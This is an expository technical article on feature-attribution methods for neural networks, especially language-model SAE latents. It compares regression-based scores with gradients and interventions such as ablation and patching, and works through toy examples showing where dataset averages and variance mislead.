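# Regression-based attribution scores for individual model predictions, and how they compare with gradient-based causal measures

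## Background: features, regression, gradients and interventions

An attribution score measures how much one feature contributed to a machine-learning model's output for a particular input. The feature may be part of the input, such as a loan applicant's income, or a quantity that the network computes internally. For an internal quantity, the person computing the score may want to know whether changing it would change the model's behaviour.

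The question can be read in several ways. One is whether high values of the feature go with high outputs across a dataset. Another is how far the output would move if the feature were slightly larger on this input. A third is what the model would have produced on this input without the feature.

These readings differ even for a toy model with a single feature. Suppose that the output is $F(x) = x^2$, that the dataset holds the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that the input in question is $x = 3$, where the output is 9. The best-fitting straight line across the dataset has a slope of 4, while the curve's slope at $x = 3$ is 6. Setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 9. The line predicts a fall of 12 and the local slope predicts a fall of 18, so the line is closer. For a small change, the local slope is closer. If $x$ goes up by 0.1, the output rises by 0.61, and the local slope predicts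 0.6 while the line predicts 0.4.

Language models show the same divergence. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked the model's internal features by their association with the output across prompts. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. The slope of the output with respect to each feature, calculated on that one prompt, closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked the example after their main analyses, under a rule that required roughly this kind of contrast, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

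### Features, latents and probes

A feature is any quantity whose contribution someone wants to score. Features include input variables and activations, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output. In a language model, the activations of one layer at one token (a word or piece of a word) form a vector $h$. A feature can be a single coordinate of $h$ or a direction given by a unit vector $d$, in which case its value is the dot product $d \cdot h$. For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the value is 2.

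Single coordinates are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Much current work therefore takes its features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and each unit j of the dictionary is an SAE latent, with activation $a_j$ and direction $d_j$. If $a_7 = 2$, latent 7 adds $2d_7$ to the reconstruction. The training objective penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the activations, so most latents have zero activation on any one input. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many latents as $h$ has coordinates, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods (Zhang, Zhang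 and colleagues, 2026).

Least-squares regression is the standard way to turn a dataset into one number per feature. Given inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ and the model's outputs on them, it picks the intercept and the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( F(x^{(i)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_j^{(i)} \Big)^2$$

The regression coefficient $\beta_j$ is the slope that the fit gives to feature j. With one feature, it equals the covariance of the feature and the output divided by the variance of the feature, which is 8/2 = 4 in the toy example. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher fits to predict a label or an output from a network's activations. The weights of a linear probe fitted by least squares are regression coefficients. Guo and colleagues point out that, for one feature and one target, a correlation is the same coefficient up to rescaling, and so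 is the difference between class means when the target is binary.

### Interventions, and why they count as causal

An intervention changes a feature while the model is running, and the model then recomputes everything downstream. We can write this as $h \mapsto h + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the edit. The common interventions differ only in $\Delta$.

Zero-ablation sets the feature to zero, so for an SAE latent the edit is $-a_j d_j$. Mean-ablation sets it to its average over some dataset, so the edit is $(\bar{a}_j - a_j) d_j$. Steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction, $\varepsilon d_j$, whatever the feature's current value. Activation patching runs the model on a second prompt, copies an activation from that run, and pastes it into the run on the first prompt. If the second prompt is $x'$ and the activation is $n$, the edit is $n(x') - n(x)$. *How to use and interpret activation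 patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for patching, including "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation".

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small worked example of an intervention. A tiny network takes a pair of truth values as input, and an output above zero counts as "true". On the input (false, true), its first hidden unit has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2. Setting that unit to 1.34 while keeping the input the same raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to true.

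Statements like this one are causal in the strict sense. A structural causal model consists of variables set from outside the model, variables that depend on them, and a function for each dependent variable that computes its value from its direct causes. An intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. A neural network already has this form, because its input comes from outside and fixed functions compute its activations and outputs. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect*, "the compute graph is the causal graph". The activations and output are deterministic for a given input and intervention, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes, so there is no noise to average away.

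A researcher can run a network twice on one input, changing one thing between the runs, and the difference in the outputs is the effect of that change. A doctor has to compare groups of people, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and go without it on the same day. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and manipulate every low-level variable of a network with perfect precision. They add that, in one sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model. We still lack a description that a person can understand.

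An intervention gives the exact effect only of the specific edit made. In the toy model, zero-ablation lowers the output by exactly 9, while mean-ablation lowers it by exactly 5. "The effect of removing the feature" is therefore undefined until we specify what replaces the feature.

### Gradients as approximations to interventions

The gradient $\nabla F$ collects the partial derivatives of the output, one per feature. Each gives the rate at which the output moves when that feature alone moves slightly. For an edit $\Delta$, calculus gives

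$$F(x + \Delta) - F(x) \approx \Delta \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

with an error that shrinks like the square of the edit's size. The right-hand side, the edit multiplied by the gradient, is the first-order effect. A familiar special case is "gradient times input", $x_j \, \partial F / \partial x_j$, which is the first-order prediction for zero-ablation with its sign reversed.

In the toy model at $x = 3$, the gradient is 6 and the regression coefficient is 4. Their predictions compare with the true effects as follows.

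| Intervention | Edit | Actual change in output | Gradient times edit | Regression coefficient times edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | −3 | −9 | −18 | −12 |
| Mean-ablation (mean is 2) | −1 | −5 | −6 | −4 |
| Steering by 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.61 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Patching from an input where x = 4 | +1 | +7 | +6 | +4 |

Only the third column shows the results of interventions. A gradient is computed at the model's current state, without changing anything. It gives an estimate of what an intervention would do, which is very accurate for small edits but sometimes poor for large ones, for instance where the output has flattened out.

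Researchers put up with the approximation because it is cheap. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for every component they want to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a linear approximation to activation patching, replaces each of those runs with a first-order effect. If $n$ is a component, $x$ the original prompt, $x'$ the second prompt, and $F$ the chosen measure of the output, the estimate is

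$$\big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n(x)}$$

Estimating the effect of every component takes three passes through the network. Two forward passes compute the activations on the two prompts, and one backward pass computes all the gradients by working out derivatives from the output back through the network. Kramár and colleagues then rank the components by estimated effect and actually patch the top-ranked ones to eliminate false positives.

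Integrated gradients deals with curvature in another way. It chooses a baseline $x'$, such as all zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j} \, dt$$

In the toy model with a baseline of zero, the gradient along the path averages 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the effect of zero-ablation. The integrated gradients scores of all the features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This property is called completeness, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) list it among the method's defining axioms in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. With several features, though, an individual score need not equal the effect of removing that feature. For example, if $F = x_1 x_2$, removing either feature alone at the point (1, 1) lowers the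 output by 1, but integrated gradients gives each feature a score of one half.

One can also average the gradient over a dataset instead of along a path. For the five toy inputs, this average is 4, the same as the regression coefficient. The two agree here because the output is quadratic and the inputs lie symmetrically around their mean, but this does not hold in general.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

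*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction between the causal structure of a model and that of the phenomenon it describes "crucial but easily overlooked". *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) illustrates it with the stock example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together. If a model is trained to predict drownings from ice cream sales, raising the sales figure in the input raises the prediction. This is a real causal effect on the prediction, but it is not evidence that ice cream sales cause drownings.

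Janzing and colleagues use separate variables for the true attribute of an object in the world and the value that someone plugs into the algorithm. Attributing the output to the model's inputs requires knowing only that the plugged-in values cause the output, not how the true attributes influence one another. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues treat a network as a causal model of its own computation without claiming that it has learned a causal model of its training data.

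Which kind of cause matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a loan applicant with a biologist. The applicant, whom a bank has turned down, needs to know what the bank's model responds to, even if the model is wrong about the world. The biologist fits a model to gene-expression data only to find the genes that determine a drug response. Most research on the internals of language models resembles the applicant's case, because the model itself is the object of study.

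Writers use the word "causal" differently depending on this choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classes all gradient-based methods as associational and says they become causal only under assumptions about the process that generated the data. This warning is sound for claims about the world but too strong for claims about the model, because a gradient is computed from the model's own equations without estimating anything from correlated data.

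### Two distinctions among scores

A feature's score can describe a whole dataset or a single prediction. Regression coefficients, correlations and average gradients are aggregate scores, with one value per feature for the whole dataset. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a linear model. The model's weights alone would give the same explanation for every input, whereas multiplying each weight by the feature's difference from a reference value, $w_j (x_j - \tilde{x}_j)$, gives each input its own explanation. A regression-based score for a single prediction similarly combines a slope from the dataset with the feature's value for that input.

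The other distinction is between observed and interventional data. In observed data, features vary together as they do across ordinary inputs, while in interventional data someone has set their values. A two-feature example from Janzing and colleagues shows how observed data can mislead. The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ ignores its second input, but the two features are always equal in the dataset. A regression of the output on $x_2$ alone therefore fits perfectly, with a slope of 1, even though setting $x_2$ by hand does not change the output. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is correctly zero, even without an intervention, because it is computed from the function itself and is not affected by the correlation in the data.

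This second distinction matters in practice because, as Guo and colleagues put it, "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional." Researchers tend to choose SAE latents by how their activations vary with some behaviour over ordinary prompts, and then steer or ablate those latents without commenting on the change from observation to intervention.

Regression can use data from either observation or intervention. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME, a method that switches parts of one input on and off at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the complex one. Its coefficients come from least squares, as a probe's can, but the data come from interventions on the input.

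## From a dataset regression to a score for one prediction

A researcher can turn regression coefficients into scores for a single prediction in a few steps.

### The scoring procedure

The researcher starts by choosing the features, the output and the dataset. For a language model, the features might be the activations of SAE latents at the last token of each prompt, the output might be the log-probability of the correct answer, and the dataset might be a few thousand prompts. The researcher runs the model on every prompt, records the features and the output, and fits the least-squares regression, which gives each feature j a slope $\beta_j$. For an input $x$, the centred contribution of feature j is

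$$c_j(x) = \beta_j (x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean over the dataset. A least-squares fit with an intercept passes through the means, so the output on this input splits exactly into

$$F(x) = \bar{F} + \sum_j c_j(x) + e(x)$$

The fitted value is the mean output plus the contributions, and $e(x)$ is the residual. Residuals average zero over the dataset, but the residual on a single input can be large, and the method assigns none of it to any feature. Because a neural network's output is deterministic, the residual comes from curvature, interactions between features, or features the researcher left out, rather than from noise.

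Subtracting the mean can change the sign of a feature's score. In *Explain Individual Predictions*, Molnar describes a linear model that predicts 1,571 bicycle rentals for a January day at 1.6 °C, against an average prediction of 4,504. Multiplying the temperature by its weight gives an effect of about +178 rentals, even though the cold is one reason the prediction is so low. The effect is positive but much smaller than on most other days. Subtracting the mean compares the day's effect with the average, so the contribution of temperature becomes negative, as it should.

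For linear models, Letzgus and colleagues describe an alternative to using the mean as the reference, which is to use an input on which the output is zero. The scores then add up to the output itself instead of its departure from the average. With the mean as reference, the centred contribution also gives a prediction about an intervention, because the predicted change in output under mean ablation is $\beta_j$ times the edit, which equals $-c_j(x)$. Guo and colleagues call the general version, a coefficient times the average edit, the "probe-implied change".

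The choice of dataset affects the slopes too. Guo and colleagues fit their probes within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length in tokens. When they pooled all the prompts of a task, differences between the groups typically accounted for most of the coefficient, so it largely reflected differences in answer and length. They also fit a separate regression for each latent, as many researchers do when latents outnumber prompts. Contributions from separate fits don't necessarily add up to the fitted value of a joint regression unless the features are uncorrelated.

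### Linear models, where the methods agree

Suppose the model is linear, $F(x) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$. If the regression includes all the features, and none is an exact linear combination of the others, the fit recovers every $w_j$ and leaves no residual. The centred contribution of feature $j$ is then $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$. These contributions add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction, as *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020) shows.

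Gradient-based scores give the same result. The gradient with respect to feature j is $w_j$ everywhere, so multiplying it by the feature's departure from the mean gives the centred contribution. Integrated gradients averages this constant along the path and multiplies it by the feature's departure from the baseline, so it also gives the centred contribution if the baseline is the mean.

Shapley values also give the score $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$ when the model is linear and the features are independent. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to a model, one adds the features in every possible order, records how much the expected output changes when feature j is added, and averages those changes. With a linear model and independent features, the change is the same in every order, so the average equals that change. *A Unified Approach to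 Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) states this result and credits an earlier observation by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it.

The baselines have to match for the scores to agree. With a weight of 3, a value of 5 and a mean of 2, every method above gives 9, but plain gradient times input gives 15 because it implicitly uses a baseline of zero. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), gradient times input, integrated gradients and zero-ablation of one feature at a time all give the same scores on a linear model when the baseline is zero.

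The treatment of absent features has to match too. One version of Shapley values fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which this version assigns as much credit to a feature with a coefficient of zero as to the correlated feature that the model uses.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show why so many methods agree. They consider any method that meets three conditions:

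- The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.

For a smooth model, every such method gives a score equal to the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method satisfies a continuity condition, the size of the model's second derivatives bounds the remainder, so the remainder is zero for a linear model. Agreement on a linear model is therefore weak evidence that a score will work on a neural network.

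### Praise and negation

A small nonlinear model is enough to separate the methods. Let $a = 1$ if a review contains praise and $b = 1$ if it contains a negation, with 0 otherwise, and let the model's sentiment score be

$$F = 2a - 4ab$$

"Good" scores 2, "not good" scores −2, and a review without praise scores 0. In the dataset, praise and negation are independent and each occurs in half of the reviews, so the four combinations are equally common.

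The average output is 0 with praise (half 2s and half −2s) and 0 without it, so the coefficient of $a$ is 0. The average output is −1 with negation and 1 without it, so the coefficient of $b$ is −2. The intercept is 1.

| Praise a | Negation b | Output F | Fitted value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

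The outputs have a variance of 2 and the residuals have a variance of 1, so the regression explains half the variance ($R^2 = 0.5$).

For a review with praise and no negation, the output is 2. The centred contribution of $a$ is 0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0, and that of $b$ is −2 × (0 − 0.5) = 1. According to these scores, the praise contributed nothing, and the absence of negation accounts for all of the fitted value of 1. The remaining 1 of the output is residual.

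Removing the praise lowers the output from 2 to 0. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $2 - 4b$, which is 2 on this input, and multiplying it by the edit of −1 gives the exact change of −2. Changing the reference doesn't correct the regression score either. Setting $a$ to its mean of 0.5 instead lowers the output by 1, but the regression still predicts no change.

The coefficient correctly describes the dataset. Removing praise lowers the output by 2 in reviews without negation and raises it by 2 in reviews with negation, and these effects cancel. The mistake is to apply the average effect to a review that we know contains no negation.

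Shapley values computed from the model itself do better here, though they don't equal the effect of removal. Adding praise before the negation feature leaves the expected output at 0. Adding it afterwards, when the absence of negation is already known, raises the expected output from 1 to 2. Praise gets the average of these changes, 0.5. The absence of negation gets 1.5, so the two scores add up to the full output of 2.

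The regression score also depends on how common negation is. If negation occurs in a fraction $p$ of reviews, the coefficient of $a$ is $2 - 4p$. The next table gives the results for the same review and model, with praise still in half of the reviews.

| Frequency of negation p | Coefficient of a | Centred contribution of a | Actual change when praise is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −2 |
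| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −2 |

In the last row, the score implies that praise lowered the output of a clearly positive review. That fit explains about 74% of the variance, more than at $p = 0.5$, so a higher $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that the score for an individual input has even the right sign. Changing the dataset here changes both the reference mean and the slope, whereas for a truly linear model it would change only the mean.

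### Other aggregates

Researchers use several other dataset-wide numbers in much the same way, and the simplest is a correlation. It is a rescaled coefficient, so it is also 0 for praise when $p = 0.5$. The rescaling removes the units, so we can't tell from a correlation of 0.7 how many points of sentiment an edit would add. The squared correlation is the share of variance that the feature explains, and using it introduces other distortions.

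A difference of class means compares a feature's average value between two groups of inputs, such as those where the model answers correctly and those where it doesn't. Its target is a label, so it ignores how far the output lies above or below the threshold, which can change the ranking of features a lot. If we label the four reviews by whether the output is positive, only the review with praise and no negation is in the positive class. The mean of $a$ is 1 in the positive class and 1/3 in the other, while the mean of $b$ is 0 and 2/3. The differences for praise and negation are equal in size, although praise had a coefficient of zero when the target was the output itself. Neither the difference of class means nor the regression coefficient includes the value of any feature on the individual input.

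An average gradient has the same problem. The gradient with respect to $a$ is 2 without negation and −2 with it, so its average is $2 - 4p$, which equals the regression coefficient and hides the difference between the two cases. Averaging centred contributions is worse, because every feature's average is zero by construction. Researchers can average absolute values instead. For the Shapley values in the balanced dataset, this gives 0.5 for praise and 1 for negation. The average for praise is no longer zero, but the averages don't show in which reviews praise raises the output and in which it lowers it.

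#### Integrated Gradient Correlation

Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, propose a dataset-wide summary that researchers could use in place of linear regression analysis. For feature j, it is

$$\text{IGC}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{IG}_j(x)\,(y - \mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_y}$$

Here $y$ is the true value of the target, $\mu_y$ is its mean, and $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true values. $\text{IG}_j$ is the integrated gradients score, averaged over baselines drawn randomly from the dataset. For each input, these scores add up to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction. That average is a constant, so multiplying by $y - \mu_y$ and averaging removes it, and the IGC scores of all the features add up to the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

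In the balanced praise example, if we treat the model as perfectly accurate, praise gets 0.25 and negation gets 0.75. This improves on the regression, which gave praise a score of zero. The positive score means that praise's contributions tend to have the same sign as the output's deviation from its mean. It doesn't mean that praise raises the output, since its contribution is +0.5 in "good" and −0.5 in "not good". The formula also gives no weight to inputs whose true value equals the mean, which here means every review without praise.

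Lelièvre and Chen applied the method to a network that predicts the luminance contrast of an image from brain scans of people viewing it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the true contrast. The primary visual area, V1, received strongly positive scores, while V2, V3 and V4 received negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen argue that the network uses these three areas to offset overestimates from V1, in which case removing them would not improve the predictions. The scores alone can't show whether this explanation is right, but intervening on those inputs could.

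The method applies only to data in which each feature, such as a location in the brain, means the same thing in every input. Image pixels don't meet this condition, because the same pixel can show part of a cat in one picture and the background in another.

#### Global weights from averaged attributions

Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work averages attributions for connections inside a language model. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but compute a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. A "virtual weight" $V_{st}$ connects an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ and depends only on the parameters of the network and the transcoder. On one prompt, $s$ directly contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the input of $t$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$.

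The virtual weight is the same on every prompt, but it can be misleading as a global measure. Every feature reads from and writes to the same limited space, so features that never fire together can still have large weights between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found a clear case in a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

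Anthropic's remedy was to weight the connections by how strongly the features fire together. Its main version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

TWERA is the average of the per-prompt contribution $a_s V_{st}$, with more weight on inputs where the target is more active. If the virtual weight is 5 but the features never fire together, TWERA is 0. If the virtual weight is 0.1 but $a_s$ is 30 whenever the target fires, TWERA is 3.

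The second case shows the drawbacks of the correction. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes, TWERA can diverge widely from the underlying weights, and it depends on the dataset that supplies the activation statistics. Inhibition is a particular problem because if $s$ reliably switches $t$ off, the two are never active together and TWERA is 0, even on a prompt where that suppression determines the answer.

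Averages over a dataset can also hide changes of sign. Turner and colleagues measured how much removing a virtual weight changes the model's loss. A weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, and they needed a lot of data to determine even the sign of its average effect.

### Reasons for using aggregates

The most obvious advantage of regression scores is that they need little computation. Once a researcher has stored the features and outputs from one pass over the dataset, a regression can score each new input with one multiplication per feature. This saves a lot of computation compared with ablating every feature on every input, but much less compared with gradients, which need only one backward pass per input.

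A regression also works where gradients are unavailable. A decision tree has no useful gradient, and a company that sells access to a model may return only its outputs. Outsiders can still regress those outputs on properties of the inputs, though not on activations the company keeps private.

Aggregates are also more stable. The gradient for praise flips between 2 and −2 from one review to the next, while a regression coefficient barely changes from one large sample of the same population to another. This stability helps when the question is about the whole population, such as which brain areas carry information about contrast.

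Filtering is another such use. Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights by a data-averaged estimate of their effect on the output distribution, a measure they describe as quite similar to TWERA. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The average suits this task because the loss they wanted to preserve is itself an average over the dataset.

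## How a feature's variance in the dataset changes its score

Two features with the same effect on a model's output can get very different scores if one varies more across the dataset. Suppose $F = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Raising either feature by one unit raises the output by one unit. But $x_1$ adds 1 to the variance of the output and $x_2$ adds 0.01, so $x_1$ gets about 99% of the explained variance and $x_2$ about 1%.

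That gap comes from scaling, so more data would not close it. A feature's variance also determines whether a regression can estimate its slope, how noisy the estimate is, and which inputs dominate the slope when a dataset mixes several groups.

### Standardized coefficients and explained variance

The standardized coefficient of feature j is

$$\beta_j^{*} = \beta_j \, \frac{s_j}{s_F}$$

where $s_j$ and $s_F$ are the standard deviations of the feature and the output. It gives the number of standard deviations by which the fitted output moves when the feature moves by one of its own. In the example, the standardized coefficients are 0.995 and 0.0995. When the features are independent, squaring a standardized coefficient gives the share of the output's variance that the feature explains. A tenfold difference in spread therefore becomes a hundredfold difference in explained variance.

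Squaring a correlation can also make a sizeable association look negligible. In an example Baguley discusses, height and earnings have a correlation of 0.24, so height explains only 5.8% of the variance in earnings, which many students learn to treat as uninteresting. Yet an increase of one standard deviation in height goes with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in earnings, which Baguley considers surprisingly large.

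The $R^2$ of a whole regression depends on spread in the same way. Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, considers a linear relationship $Y = aX + \epsilon$ in which we know the slope $a$ exactly. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{a^2 \, \text{Var}(X)}{a^2 \, \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

With $a = 1$ and a noise variance of 1, $R^2$ is 0.5 if $X$ has a variance of 1, and about 0.01 if $X$ has a variance of 0.01. Changing $X$ by one unit has the same effect in both cases.

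Ranking features by statistical significance has the same problem, because a t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and the standard error shrinks as the feature's spread grows. *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, a note based on work by the statistician Johan Bring, shows that ranking features by t-statistic is equivalent to ranking them by a standardized effect that uses only the part of each feature's spread that the other features don't explain.

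In *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, the epidemiologists Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) rejected both quantities as measures of effect because they mix effect with spread. Suppose that each gram of a drug taken in pregnancy lowers birth weight by 20 grams in two cities. Birth weight has a standard deviation of 500 grams in both, but drug use has a standard deviation of 5 grams in one city and 1 gram in the other. The standardized coefficients are −0.2 and −0.04, so the drug appears five times as harmful in the first city, although each gram lowers birth weight by the same amount in both.

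*Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization* shows more generally that if two populations differ only in the variance of one predictor, all their correlations and standardized coefficients can differ, so the populations appear to have different causal processes.

Standardizing does address a real problem, because raw coefficients depend on units. If someone doubles an SAE latent's activation and halves its direction, the reconstruction stays the same but the regression coefficient halves. Specifying an edit, such as zero-ablation, also solves this problem, and it doesn't use the feature's variance in the dataset. A latent with an activation of 4 and a coefficient of 0.5 has a predicted change of −2 under zero-ablation. After the rescaling, the activation is 8 and the coefficient is 0.25, so the predicted change is still −2. The centred contribution also stays the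 same, because it is already in units of the output. The scaling distortion arises when someone uses a standardized coefficient or a variance share alone to judge what mattered on one input.

### Constant features

Regression can't estimate a slope for a feature that never varies. Suppose that $F = x_1 + 2x_2$ and that $x_2$ equals 5 on every input in the dataset. The variance of $x_2$ and its covariance with the output are both zero, so the formula for the slope gives 0/0. A slope of 2 with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0 with an intercept of 10 fit the data equally well.

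Software may still return a number for a constant feature. As Shalizi explains, regularized regression chooses among equally good fits by an extra criterion, such as a preference for small coefficients. The constant feature $x_2$ then gets a coefficient of zero only because the data contain no evidence about its effect, even though setting it to zero would lower the output by 10.

The centred contribution of $x_2$ is zero whatever slope we choose, because $x_2$ always equals its mean of 5. This correctly gives the effect of mean-ablation, which replaces 5 with 5, but not the effect of zero-ablation. The gradient here is 2, so it correctly predicts a change of 0 under mean-ablation and −10 under zero-ablation.

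Whether the zero score is a defect depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose every prompt in a dataset begins with an instruction to answer in English, so some latent is equally active on all of them. That latent can't explain why the model was more confident on one prompt than on another, so a comparison between prompts should leave it out. But ablating it might change the language of every answer, so a score of zero doesn't mean the latent is unused.

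Constant features are common in language-model experiments because prompts often share a template. In prompts of the form "The capital of X is", the activations at "capital" and "of" are the same for every country, because in a left-to-right model they depend only on tokens that come before the country. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues zero-ablate a latent at every position but the first, which can change activations that were constant across the dataset. They prove that data on the features and outputs alone cannot determine the effect of such a change.

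Regression is only a little more useful for a feature that varies slightly than for one that is constant. If $x_2$ alternated between 4.9 and 5.1, a regression could estimate its slope, but zero-ablation would move the feature 50 standard deviations from its mean. The estimate would be useful for predicting the effect of ablation only if the slope near 5 held down to 0. The gradient at 5 requires the same assumption.

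### Rarely active features and noisy coefficients

The standard formula for the sampling variance of a regression coefficient is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\beta}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n \, \text{Var}(x_j) \, (1 - R_j^2)}$$

Here $\hat{\beta}_j$ is the slope estimated from a sample, $n$ is the number of inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the residuals, and $R_j^2$ is the share of feature j's variance that the other features explain. The estimate gets noisier as the feature's own variance falls or its correlation with other features rises. An $R_j^2$ of 0.9 multiplies the standard error by about 3.2.

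SAE latents are inactive on most inputs, so their variance is low. A binary latent that fires on a fraction $p$ of prompts has variance $p(1-p)$. The table below compares two independent latents that each raise the output by exactly 1 when they fire. The standard errors assume 1,000 prompts and a residual variance of 1.

| | Fires on 1% of prompts | Fires on 50% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| True coefficient | 1 | 1 |
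| Variance of the latent | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Share of the variance that the two latents explain | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Standard error of the coefficient | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Centred contribution on a prompt where it fires | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Actual change when ablated to zero on that prompt | −1 | −1 |

The rare latent fires on only about ten of the thousand prompts, so its coefficient depends almost entirely on those ten. Estimating it as precisely as the common latent's coefficient would require about 25,000 prompts. In the bottom two rows, zero-ablating either latent has the same effect, but the rare one has nearly twice the centred contribution because its mean is close to zero.

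A firing rate of 1% is high for an SAE latent. Guo and colleagues used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, about 41 of which are active at a time, so the average latent fires on about one token in 400. The SAE they used for Gemma 2 9B has 131,072 latents with about 32 active, so the average latent fires on about one token in 4,096. A latent with that rate would probably not fire on the last token of any prompt in a set of 1,000. Latents relevant to a task fire more often than this on the task's prompts, and researchers usually discard the latents that fire least often before fitting anything. Guo and colleagues kept only latents whose firing rates fell within a set interval, which left 648 for Gemma 2 9B.

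Noise also affects which features a researcher selects. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on 1% of the prompts and have no effect. If the errors are roughly normal, about 50 of these latents will have estimated coefficients above 0.62 in absolute value. A latent that fires on half the prompts and has a true coefficient of 0.5 would usually rank below all 50. Ranking by t-statistic would put it far above them, since its t-statistic would be around 8. But it would also rank well above a rare latent with a true coefficient of 1, whose t-statistic would be only about 3.

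The formula can understate the noise for rare latents, because it assumes the residuals have the same variance on every prompt. For a binary latent, the coefficient is the mean output on prompts where it fires minus the mean output on the rest. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 2 on the ten prompts where it fires and 1 on the other 990, the true standard error is about 0.63. The formula still gives 0.32, because the ten prompts barely affect the overall residual variance. A network's residuals come from curvature, interactions and missing features, so there is no reason to expect them to be equally large when a rare latent fires.

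An intervention on one prompt has none of this sampling noise. If a latent fires on only one prompt in the dataset, a researcher can ablate it there and measure the effect exactly. The gradient on that prompt also doesn't depend on the number of other prompts.

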